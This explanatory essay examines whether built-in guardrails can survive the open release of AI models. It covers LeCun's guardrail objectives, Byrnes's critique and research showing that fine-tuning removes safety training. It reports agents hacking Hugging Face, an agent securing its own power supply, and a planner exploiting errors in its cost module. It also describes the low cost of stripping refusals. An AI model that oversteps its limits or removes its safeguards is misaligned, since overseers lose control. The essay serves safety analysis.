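# Open release of new AI architectures and the removability of built-in guardrails

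## The case for safe design and the case for open release

In artificial intelligence (AI), open release means making a research paper, program code or a trained model available to anyone. A guardrail is any part or property of an AI system meant to keep it from causing harm. Open release is in tension with guardrails because a person who can download a model can also change it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds that developers can build guardrails into the design of future AI systems and that the systems most people depend on should be open. Whether he can be right about both depends on what happens to a guardrail when people who did not build it, and may not want it, control the system.

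### What a developer trains and releases

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its architecture is its design, which includes the parts, the connections between them and the way developers train them. Its weights are the numbers set during training. At first, the weights produce nonsense. The developer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how much each output differs from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Two laboratories can train the same architecture on different examples and end up with models that behave quite differently.

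Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Developers use the same technique for safety training, which teaches an already capable model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Both change the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can continue training the model toward different behavior.

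Developers can release more or less of a model. A paper describes the architecture. Training code lets other people train the same design if they can pay for the computing power and find the data. The weights, with the code that runs them, are the finished model. People, including LeCun, often call all of this "open source", but the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* treats models with public weights as not fully open-source. The training data and the means of repeating the training may stay private.

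Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's interface, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains, so the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because copies already on other people's machines would keep working even if the company stopped offering the file.

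### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun set out his commitments to safe design and open release in a lecture to Harvard's mathematics department on 28 March 2024, when he worked at Meta and New York University. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) says an advanced AI system needs to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The words "not by fine-tuning" are a criticism of language models.

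His technical complaint about them starts from the way they write, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose that each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a hundred, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concluded that such models could not be made factual, non-toxic or controllable without a major redesign. The formula does not prove this, because it assumes a constant error rate and a model that never recovers from a bad step. In practice, a model can revise its draft, and a separate program can test code or check a proof. LeCun partly acknowledged this in 2026, when he described coding and mathematics as the two areas where language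 models can invent new things a little and gave automatic checking as one reason.

He also has a simpler complaint that does not depend on the formula. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions, but a long tail of other prompts always lies outside the training set. Safety training has the same gap. A user who finds a prompt the designers did not anticipate can get an answer the model was supposed to withhold, which is known as a jailbreak.

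LeCun proposes objective-driven AI as the replacement. Such a system uses a world model to predict the results of its actions, then searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty. One part of the penalty measures how far the plan would leave the system from its goal. Other parts, the guardrail objectives, measure danger, and the system must keep them low whatever its task. A household robot sent to fetch coffee would reject any plan that involves knocking someone over, because the penalty would be too high. In the Harvard slides, LeCun defined guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and wrote that they can make a system "safe by construction".

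LeCun has repeated the claim since, with a few qualifications. In a July 2025 interview, he said that a system of this kind could do nothing except accomplish its objective subject to its guardrails. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he added that how to design or train the guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. He compared the chance of an AI system doing something dangerous to the chance of the next jetliner blowing up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests and get official approval.

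That answer covers how a product reaches the market but not what happens afterwards, where the comparison with aircraft works against open release. Licensed operators and mechanics run and maintain an airliner throughout its life, and a regulator can ground it, but nobody can take a model out of use once people have downloaded it.

By June 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models. On 23 June he spoke at UN Open Source Week in New York, which Richardson (2026) describes in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. He said that language models are to some extent "intrinsically unsafe", and that objective-driven systems would have guardrails "that cannot be jailbroken" because the designer puts the objective directly into the procedure the system uses to choose its actions. The United Nations transcript also records his condition for this claim, "assuming their world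 model is accurate".

Even if the condition holds, the guardrail is "immutable" only in the sense that the system and its ordinary users cannot change it. A jailbreak works through the input and leaves the model unchanged, so it could not switch off a guardrail built into the planning procedure. That would be a real gain over safety training. But anyone with the code and the weights can edit the procedure itself.

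In his most recent remarks, LeCun places much of the responsibility for safety on the people who run AI systems. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports an interview he gave after a run of incidents that included OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and badly built sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. He may well be right about those cases, but oversight of an openly released model falls to whoever downloads it, and some of those people will not want to provide it. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (in Korean), reports that LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models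 not to give dangerous answers. The claim about fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with his statement in June that users can always jailbreak a fine-tuned model, unless he meant only that fine-tuning lowers the risk.

### "MUST be open source"

LeCun makes the second commitment near the end of the same Harvard lecture. He argues that people will soon deal with the digital world through AI assistants, and that the platforms underneath those assistants "MUST be open source". He then lists the policy consequences: the platforms will be open, guardrail objectives "will be shared for safety", and the public will do the training and fine-tuning, with linguistic, cultural and interest groups each adapting the base model to suit themselves. Everyone would therefore be free to alter the model that contains the shared guardrails, and the list includes no mechanism for keeping those guardrails fixed while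 people change the rest.

LeCun's reasons for openness are mainly political. He told the UN audience that every AI system has biases, and that if a handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China supply all the assistants, they will shape what everybody else reads and hears. He argued that people need a choice of assistants for the same reason that they need a varied press. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying at the VivaTech fair in Paris that month that without such variety democracy is "in big trouble". He had a recent example of dependence in the United States' block on foreigners using Fable and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, reports that he likened the move to banning the printing press.

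He also argues that openness makes systems safer. More people look at open software, so they find and fix its faults sooner, and much academic research on AI safety relies on models that researchers can run and modify on their own machines. Casper and colleagues agree about the research, noting that the open release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent scientists study the safety of a system close to the frontier. The point about fixing faults applies less well to AI. Users of ordinary software usually want a fault fixed and install the repair, but someone who prefers a model without its guardrail has no reason to install it, and the old copy will keep running.

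At the UN, LeCun restated without reservation that once an open platform exists, "anybody can take this open platform and fine tune it for their own purpose" (quoted in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). The platform he has in mind is being developed as Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project earlier in 2026, with LeCun as its chief science advisor. Participants train one shared model by exchanging weights, while each keeps its own data locally. The AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* page reports a first result in which four sites in India, Australia and Virginia trained shared models this way.

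In 2024 LeCun pictured a single future platform that would be open and have shared guardrail objectives. But Tapestry, the open platform he is promoting in 2026, is for language models, which he calls intrinsically unsafe, while a company is developing the objective-driven systems he calls safe. He sees no great danger in Tapestry because he thinks language models are not very smart. The case is harder if objective-driven systems work as he hopes, approach human ability, and are then released openly, as he wants for AI platforms in general.

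In the conversation with Manyika, a Google executive, LeCun argues at length for publishing research and code. He says that scientists who must publish cannot fool themselves as easily, that good researchers will not join a laboratory that silences them, and that problems as hard as machine intelligence need the whole scientific community. Asked about safety and geopolitics, he grants that one could raise the threshold for making research public, but says this would slow progress. How much of its own work AMI Labs publishes is a separate matter from what he recommends to others.

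### Where a guardrail can sit

Developers can put a guardrail in five places:

- **A filter around the model:** separate software that checks what goes in and what comes out, and blocks what looks harmful.
- **Trained behaviour:** a tendency in the weights, such as refusing dangerous requests, that safety training puts there.
- **Missing knowledge or goals:** a gap left on purpose, so that the model does not know how to do a certain harm or has no aims of its own to pursue.
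- **A cost term used in planning:** LeCun's guardrail objective, which counts against every dangerous plan the system considers.
- **Hardware:** a chip or machine that refuses to run a model at all, or refuses to run an altered one.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also wants safety from the start, though he is far more worried about misuse. In June 2025 he launched an organisation called LawZero in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it is building an AI meant to be honest and to serve as a guardrail for other systems. Even if that AI is honest, as a guardrail it is a filter, and it protects only those who leave it running. Casper and colleagues say external filters are valuable to release alongside an open-weight model but trivial for the user to disable.

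Of the five, only hardware is entirely absent from the download. A guardrail objective might be a few lines of code or a trained network with its own weights, and a full release includes it either way.

### The argument against relying on built-in guardrails

The case that built-in guardrails do not make open release safe has six premises:

1. A built-in guardrail can keep a system safe.
2. The developer releases the system openly, with its weights and code.
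3. Whoever holds a copy can change any part of it.
4. A holder can take out the guardrail cheaply and keep most of the system's competence.
5. Some holders will do so.
6. The unguarded copies do serious harm that guarded systems do not prevent.

Therefore, built-in guardrails do not make open release safe.

The first premise grants LeCun that guardrail objectives can be designed to work. He says himself that nobody has solved this problem, and a critic could object on that ground alone. Granting the premise separates the question of whether a guardrail works from whether every copy has it, since a guardrail might work perfectly in the developer's copy and still be absent from someone else's.

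The third premise describes how released models work today. Casper and colleagues write that people can modify these models arbitrarily, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, adds that nobody can recall them. A lock outside the model, such as one in the chip, could make the premise false.

More depends on the fourth premise. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make tampering (changing a released model so that its guardrails no longer work) onerous. If they are right, a guardrail should be judged by how much money, data and skill it takes to defeat it and still have a useful model. A guardrail that costs a few dollars to remove offers almost no protection against anyone who wants to remove it. One that costs about as much to remove as training a new model would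 protect against nearly everyone, and the few who could afford to remove it could build an unguarded system anyway. The premise also includes competence because a model that loses its abilities along with its guardrail is not much use to a criminal.

The fifth premise is already documented for language models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered versions of open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Many people who remove a text model's safeguards may mean no harm, which is consistent with the fifth premise because the argument doesn't introduce harm until the sixth.

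Someone could accept the conclusion and still favour open release, if they think a few companies controlling everyone's information is worse than the damage unguarded copies will do. LeCun sometimes leans this way, as when he told the UN that governments should weigh the security worries against the loss of open access. But he does not rely on this argument, because he denies that the damage will be great.

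He rejects the sixth premise, which combines a claim about harm with a claim about defence. In the Harvard lecture and at the UN he disputed none of the other five, and he wants the second and much of the third to be true. On harm, he says that language models almost never provide information that a textbook or library would not, and that building a biological weapon takes much more than a recipe. On defence, he expects good AI to beat bad AI because people with good intentions are more numerous and better equipped.

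LeCun's answer on harm depends on the limits of language models, but he expects his own kind of system to overcome those limits, perhaps within decades and perhaps sooner. If someone removed the guardrail objectives from a human-level planning system, he could rely only on his answer on defence.

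## How a guardrail objective works in a planning system

The guardrail objectives in LeCun's lectures come from a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). It sketches a complete agent, a system that perceives the world, plans and acts. LeCun credits most of the ideas to other people. The planning method comes from optimal control, a branch of engineering that has used predictive models to plan actions since the 1950s. He expected the agent to take many years to build.

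### The parts of the agent

In the coffee-fetching robot, for example, a perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world, such as where the cup is and who is standing nearby. This estimate is a set of numbers that leaves out details irrelevant to the task. The world model predicts the state that would follow from a given state and action. By applying it repeatedly, the robot can work out where a long series of actions would lead before it moves. The actor proposes the actions, and a short-term memory stores the states the robot encounters or predicts, along with the cost of each.

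The cost module gives every state a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. The agent acts to keep this number low over time. Guardrail objectives belong in the part of the module called the intrinsic cost, which the designer sets and training never changes. LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost terms for a robot include terms for a low battery, extreme heat and the handling of dangerous tools, as well as social terms that make praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

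The rest of the cost module is the critic, a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent trains it on past states from memory and the costs that followed them. With a good critic, the agent doesn't need to simulate the distant future in detail.

The configurator prepares the other parts for each task. For example, it might set perception to pick out cups. It also sets the weight of each cost term. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a complex task into steps.

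LeCun also assumes that every part is differentiable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that this lets a module estimate how changes in its own input would affect a score and pass that information back to the modules before it. The actor can then improve a plan gradually by adjusting each action slightly to lower the predicted cost.

An agent of this kind acts in one of two modes. In Mode-2 it plans. The actor proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the results, the cost module scores them, and the actor revises the series until the score is low. The agent carries out only the first action or first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. This is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, so the agent can also train a policy, a network that goes straight from the current state to an action, to imitate the plans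 that Mode-2 produces. In Mode-1 the agent follows this policy, without using the world model or the cost module to choose the action.

### The planning rule

In the 2022 paper LeCun adds all the costs together and sums them over the predicted states. In the Harvard slides, LeCun separates the task from the guardrails. The task cost applies to the final state, and the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. The agent then chooses its plan by this rule:

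a* = argminₐ [ T(sₙ) + Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ Gᵢ(sₜ) ], where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is a possible plan, a series of n actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, and a* is the plan the agent chooses.
- argminₐ means "the plan a that makes the following expression smallest".
- s₀ is the current state, and sₜ is the predicted state after t actions, so sₙ is the final one.
- Pred is the world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action.
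- T(sₙ) is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal.
- Gᵢ(sₜ) is the cost that guardrail number i assigns to the state sₜ.
- wᵢ is a multiplier that sets how much guardrail i counts. LeCun calls these multipliers weights, but they are different from the weights of a neural network.
- Σₜ adds up the costs over the predicted states s₁ to sₙ, and Σᵢ adds up the results over all the guardrails.

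Suppose the robot has two plans for bringing the coffee. Plan A takes the shortest route, and the world model predicts that the robot will knock over a child on the way. Plan B goes around the child and takes longer. The robot has one guardrail, with a multiplier of 1.

| | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total with guardrail | Total without guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
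| Plan B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The robot chooses plan B with the guardrail and plan A without it. The same world model predicts the same collision in both cases, but without the guardrail the collision adds nothing to the total.

Whether a guardrail changes the robot's behavior also depends on its multiplier, w. Plan A has a cost of 2 + 10w and plan B has a cost of 5, so the planner picks plan A whenever w is below 0.3. A guardrail can therefore be present in the code and score every state correctly without changing what the robot does.

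A sufficiently valuable task can also outweigh a guardrail that is one term in a sum. If the safe route were so long that plan B had a task cost of 13, the robot would choose plan A at 12, even with its guardrail in place. A designer can make this less likely with a very large penalty, or can use a hard constraint, which rejects any plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a set limit, however good the plan is otherwise. LeCun said in an interview that the system would pursue its objective "subject to" its guardrails, which sounds like a hard constraint, but the equations in his paper and the diagrams in his slides use terms in a sum.

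The world model may predict several possible futures for one plan. LeCun allows the agent to plan for either the average case or the worst case, so the designer has to choose between them as well as write the guardrail. For example, a third plan might have a task cost of 2 and a one in a hundred chance of an accident that the guardrail scores at 100. Its average total is 3, so a robot that plans for the average would prefer it to plan B, while one that plans for the worst case would score it at 102 and reject it.

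### What removing a guardrail does to the plan

The robot's switch from plan B to plan A illustrates a general result. Write T for the task cost of a plan and G for its total guardrail cost, with the multipliers included. Let P be the plan with the lowest T + G, which the guarded agent chooses, and let Q be the plan with the lowest T, which the agent chooses once the guardrail is gone. Q has the lowest task cost of all the available plans, and P is one of those plans, so

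T(Q) ≤ T(P)

Removing a guardrail therefore never raises the lowest task cost the agent can predict. The same is true of removing a hard constraint, because the agent can still choose any plan it could before, as well as the plans the constraint ruled out.

The predicted danger can only stay the same or rise. The guarded agent chose P over Q, so T(P) + G(P) ≤ T(Q) + G(Q). Rearranging gives

G(Q) − G(P) ≥ T(P) − T(Q) ≥ 0

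The guardrail cost, which is the guardrail's measure of danger, rises by at least as much as the task cost falls. In the robot example, it rises by 10 while the task cost falls by 3.

The proof assumes that the agent finds the best plan, and it applies only to predicted costs. A real agent may miss the best plan or predict wrongly, so removing the guardrail could make its actual performance worse.

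LeCun says a guardrail is reliable only if the system's world model is accurate. A robot cannot avoid knocking over a child if it cannot predict the collision. But the same predictions help the robot carry out its task, and it can still make them after someone removes the guardrail. Improving the world model to make the guardrail more reliable therefore also makes an unguarded copy more capable.

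### Planners that already exist

Researchers have built working planners along these lines. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes one that controls a robot arm. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts a compact numerical summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. The team first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second, smaller network on under 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of an arm's movements.

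To give the arm a goal, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the summary of the current camera image, s is the gripper's current position, P is the world model's prediction of the summary after the actions, and z_g is the summary of the goal picture. The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the predicted summary and those in the goal summary. The computer tries hundreds of random sequences of actions, generates new ones similar to the best, and repeats this several times, which takes about 16 seconds per action.

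The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They reached a target position in every trial. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. These longer tasks required intermediate goal pictures. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Predictions become less accurate the further ahead the planner looks.

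The published objective measures only the distance to the goal picture. It has no guardrail term, so a plan that breaks something on the way scores no worse than one that does not, provided that the final summary is the same. The researchers did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but only because the model had seen few larger movements and could not predict them well. Meta published the code with the paper, and anyone who uses the planner as published has no guardrail to remove. The omission is understandable in a tabletop research robot, but V-JEPA 2 is therefore evidence for LeCun's method of planning and not for his method of keeping the planner safe.

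Other teams have added safety measures to planners of this type. In *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), one of the comparison methods adds a term to the planning cost that favours plans close to states already known to be safe. This term is a guardrail objective in LeCun's sense. Another method leaves the planning unchanged and overrides unsafe actions afterwards, so it works more like a filter around the planner.

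In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on simulated parking with a car and with a tractor and trailer. They used a frozen world model from a paper LeCun co-wrote. The model had not been directly taught about physical positions or safety, so they had to train further networks to turn its predictions into quantities such as the distance to an obstacle.

One version added a large penalty to any plan that the system predicted would cause a collision. This is close to the guardrail objective LeCun describes. Between 12.5 and 41.7 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, still ended in a collision, a jackknifed trailer or a vehicle outside the permitted area. Kim and colleagues blame prediction errors and also note that a finite penalty cannot guarantee that the system stays within a limit. The result does not show which problem caused more of the failures.

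The paper's own method is a shield that acts as a hard constraint. It checks every plan against the physical limits, with a margin for prediction error calibrated on 1,000 separate runs. It accepts only the part of a plan that leaves the vehicle able to stop safely. None of the 288 test runs was unsafe.

When the team switched off the shield but kept the rest of the planner, the share of unsafe tractor-trailer runs rose from zero to 34.4 per cent. Actual performance also got worse, as the proof allows, with the success rate falling from 82.3 to 60.4 per cent. A driver who jackknifes a trailer has failed to park it, so in this task the shield protected the goal as well as the surroundings. Many guardrails don't protect the goal. A robot that knocks over a child can still deliver the coffee, and a system that helps a criminal can do exactly what the criminal asked. Even in the parking task,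 the planner without its shield succeeded more often than every competing method in the comparison.

### To whom the guardrail is immutable

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)" to prevent an uncontrolled drift toward bad behaviour. Protecting the intrinsic cost from the agent's learning is a different problem from protecting it from changes made by people.

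Training changes the weights of the critic, the policy and the world model, but the designer can leave the intrinsic cost out of it. The guardrail will then give the same score to the same input, however much the agent experiences. If the agent is capable enough to edit files on its own computer, the designer also has to deny it access to the files that store the guardrail.

The configurator could still weaken the guardrail from inside the agent. LeCun allows it to adjust the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times, but he also warns that complex adjustments could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". In the coffee example, a multiplier below 0.3 had the same effect as deleting the guardrail. The designer would therefore have to hold constant both the guardrails' formulas and their multipliers.

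Mode-1 leaves a larger gap because the policy acts without consulting the cost module. It avoids danger only to the extent that it has learned to imitate guarded plans, so in a new situation it may take an action that the planner would have rejected. LeCun makes the same complaint about fine-tuned language models. His claim that nobody can jailbreak a guardrail objective applies to an agent that is planning. For the claim to hold in Mode-1, the agent would have to check every action against the cost module first, which would sacrifice some of the speed that makes Mode-1 useful.

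Whether someone can modify a guardrail from outside the program depends on who holds the code. LeCun states the requirement but proposes no mechanism to enforce it. A company that runs the agent on its own computers can enforce it with ordinary security, since users can only send requests. The company loses that control when it releases the code and weights. A programmer can mark a value as constant so the program cannot alter it while running, but anyone with the source code can change the value and run the program again.

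### Is a separate cost module easier to remove?

In a released system, a guardrail built into the design is arguably easier to remove than one that comes from fine-tuning. Safety training in a language model changes weights that also serve the model's other abilities. A guardrail objective is a separate function in a known place, and the agent adds its output to a sum that works equally well without it. Someone can remove the function without any training data and leave the world model intact.

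AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the same feature as an advantage. In the comments on his article *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he notes that such an agent stores its world model and its critic in separate data structures. Each may be an unreadable mass of numbers, but the developer knows where it is, what it does and how training updates it. This gives safety researchers more ways to intervene, which anyone who wants to undo their work can also use.

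A separate module is also easier to inspect. A buyer or regulator could compare an agent's cost module with the published version and spot a missing guardrail, whereas finding a change in trained behaviour might take extensive testing. Inspection protects people who want a guarded agent and worry about getting an altered one, but it doesn't stop someone who deliberately alters an agent and won't let anyone inspect it.

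The counterargument is that a guardrail affects more than the sum. The critic learned to predict the intrinsic cost while the guardrail was part of it, so after someone deletes the guardrail, the critic will still predict high costs for situations that used to lead to danger. If it adds 4 to the cost of plan A, the totals are 6 for plan A and 5 for plan B, and the robot still goes around the child. A policy that learned from guarded plans would also keep choosing similar actions, since it doesn't use the cost module to choose them. One reader of Byrnes's article made the related point that values and planning can leak from one part of an agent into another, so the labels on the parts may be misleading.

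The guardrail's leftover effects would probably fade after its removal, because the critic and the policy in LeCun's design can keep training while the agent operates. The critic would learn from new records that no longer include the guardrail cost, and the policy would learn from unguarded plans. A critic that steers the agent away from danger might get little experience of the situations it needs to relearn, but the memory also stores imagined states, so the critic could relearn some of those situations without the agent entering them.

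In Kim and colleagues' parking experiment, unsafe runs appeared as soon as they switched the shield off. Their planner had no critic or policy that had learned from shielded plans, so no learned effect of the shield remained. An agent with a critic and a policy might keep behaving safely for longer, but nobody can estimate how long from a parking simulation. LeCun's slides place guardrails at every level of planning, from the choice of a route down to single movements. Someone would have to remove several terms instead of one, which is more work but the same kind of task.

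A guardrail that exists only in the cost module is probably easier to remove than safety training. If its effects have spread into the critic and the policy, removing them means changing trained behaviour, which may take about as much work as removing safety training. This counts somewhat against LeCun's preference for design over fine-tuning, because the part of his guardrail most likely to survive modification by others is the part the agent learned.

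### What to write in the cost module

Byrnes's main criticism is that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost, a problem that arises before anyone tries to remove it. He thinks several of LeCun's examples would make an agent harder to control. If low battery charge is a cost, an agent that expects people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Deleting these terms would not be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn. Almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell, is also easier to achieve with more resources and less interference.

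The social terms are meant to counteract such incentives, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, and Byrnes tries to fill in the details. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The designer could train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes warns that an agent minimising this cost might strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, because they would seem happy and thank it.

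Byrnes's technical explanation is that the frozen network and the critic will both make mistakes, because they have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training. A planner that searches for the lowest cost will tend to find the mistakes that make a bad plan look good. This is worse than ordinary error because a more powerful search finds more of these mistakes. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people have something like an intrinsic cost and are sometimes kind. In July 2026 he was still publishing on how to give AI human-like social drives.

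Roman Leventov, who commented on drafts of the article, replied that LeCun's design might be workable with changes. He treats immutability as a matter of degree, because even a fixed cost module changes when engineers release a new version. He therefore describes the module as learning very slowly under human supervision. Engineers could slow learning in the world model too, giving critics, monitoring tools and people time to keep up. He also suggested training separate networks to translate the agent's internal states into readable text, and adding an "altruism controller" to monitor the balance between the agent's concern for people and its other motives.

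Slower learning would help with a difficulty that Byrnes raised in the same discussion. The intrinsic cost may read the world model's internal states, which change as the world model learns. A fixed guardrail that penalises a particular pattern of numbers could stop working if the pattern came to stand for something else. Leventov's proposal gives engineers a chance to notice and correct this, but it does not specify what the cost module should contain. Byrnes has the stronger case on that question, and LeCun largely conceded it in 2025 when he said that designing guardrails is "not a solved problem".

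Byrnes asks whether a guardrail would work, which is a separate question from whether someone who has the system could remove it. Even a cost module that nobody could delete might contain the wrong instructions.

Solving one of the two problems can make the other harder. If designers are unlikely to get the cost module right at the first attempt, someone has to be able to correct it after release, so locking it permanently would be dangerous. Leventov's slow, supervised revision suits a developer who controls every copy, but after an open release, anyone who can improve the guardrail in their copy can also remove it.

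## What happened to safety training in released language models

LeCun's planning systems are still research prototypes, so most evidence about what other people do to guardrails after release comes from language models. The guardrail built into these models is safety training, and since 2023 researchers have measured how well it survives when someone else trains the model further.

### Ability first, refusal later

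A language model learns most of what it can do during pretraining, the first stage of training, when the developer trains it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. To predict virology papers or program code well, it has to pick up some virology and some programming. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It teaches the model to refuse, but the model retains the virology it learned. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

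Safety training also changes the model less than its behaviour suggests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that the training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews later findings that refusal needs only a small fraction of the network's neurons and can depend on a single pattern in its internal activity.

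*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a more general explanation called elasticity, which compares a model to a spring. Each body of training data pulls the model towards itself. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the strength of the pull as

Fᵢ ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(p_θ ‖ p_Dᵢ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Fᵢ is the pull of dataset i, and ∝ means "is proportional to".
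- |Dᵢ| is the size of the dataset.
- p_θ is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible texts, and p_Dᵢ is the corresponding set for the dataset.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and Δ means the change in it.

If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the safety data, the same change in divergence produces a pull towards pretraining a million times stronger than the pull towards safety. The model resists safety training from the start, and later fine-tuning can make it revert towards its pretrained behaviour. More safety training of the same kind may not help much, because the 2024 paper reports that more deeply aligned models revert faster when someone trains them in the opposite direction.

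Elasticity explains why models lose safety training easily, but it does not fully explain why they lose so little else. If tampering simply returned a model to its pretrained state, the model would continue whatever text it received and be a poor assistant. In practice, altered models still follow instructions and have mainly lost their refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes refusal as depending on a routing mechanism that fine-tuning can disrupt. This account fits the pattern better and would also explain why a developer can often restore refusal.

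### Removing refusals on purpose

Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, released the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023 after putting a great deal of work into their safety training. By October, two groups of researchers had shown that deliberate fine-tuning could remove most of that training's effects.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested models on 330 harmful requests covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The smallest Llama 2 chat model received a 5, the highest score for harmfulness, on 0.3 per cent of its answers. This share rose to 50 per cent after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples and to 80 per cent after 100. By comparison, safety training for such models uses thousands or even millions of examples.

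The same team got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. The researchers told OpenAI before they published, so it could change its service. Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

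In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model on one graphics processor for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95 per cent, and the altered one refused 5. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on a test of everyday reasoning went from 0.82 to 0.83. These gains are too small to matter, but they show that removing the guardrail did not measurably reduce the model's general ability.

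A low refusal rate does not show that the answers would help a criminal much. Lermen and colleagues thought models of that generation had limited potential for misuse, but warned about later ones. They withheld the altered weights and their exact method.

Removing safety training became faster as techniques improved. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that it took hundreds of hours on a graphics processor in 2022 and minutes in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also says that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

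The cost of removing safety training has stayed low for much more capable models. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluators found that its dual-use abilities, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, were similar to those of the closed models GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. An expert could cut its refusals on standard tests from 100 to 5 per cent with about 10 hours of work and less than $500 of computing.

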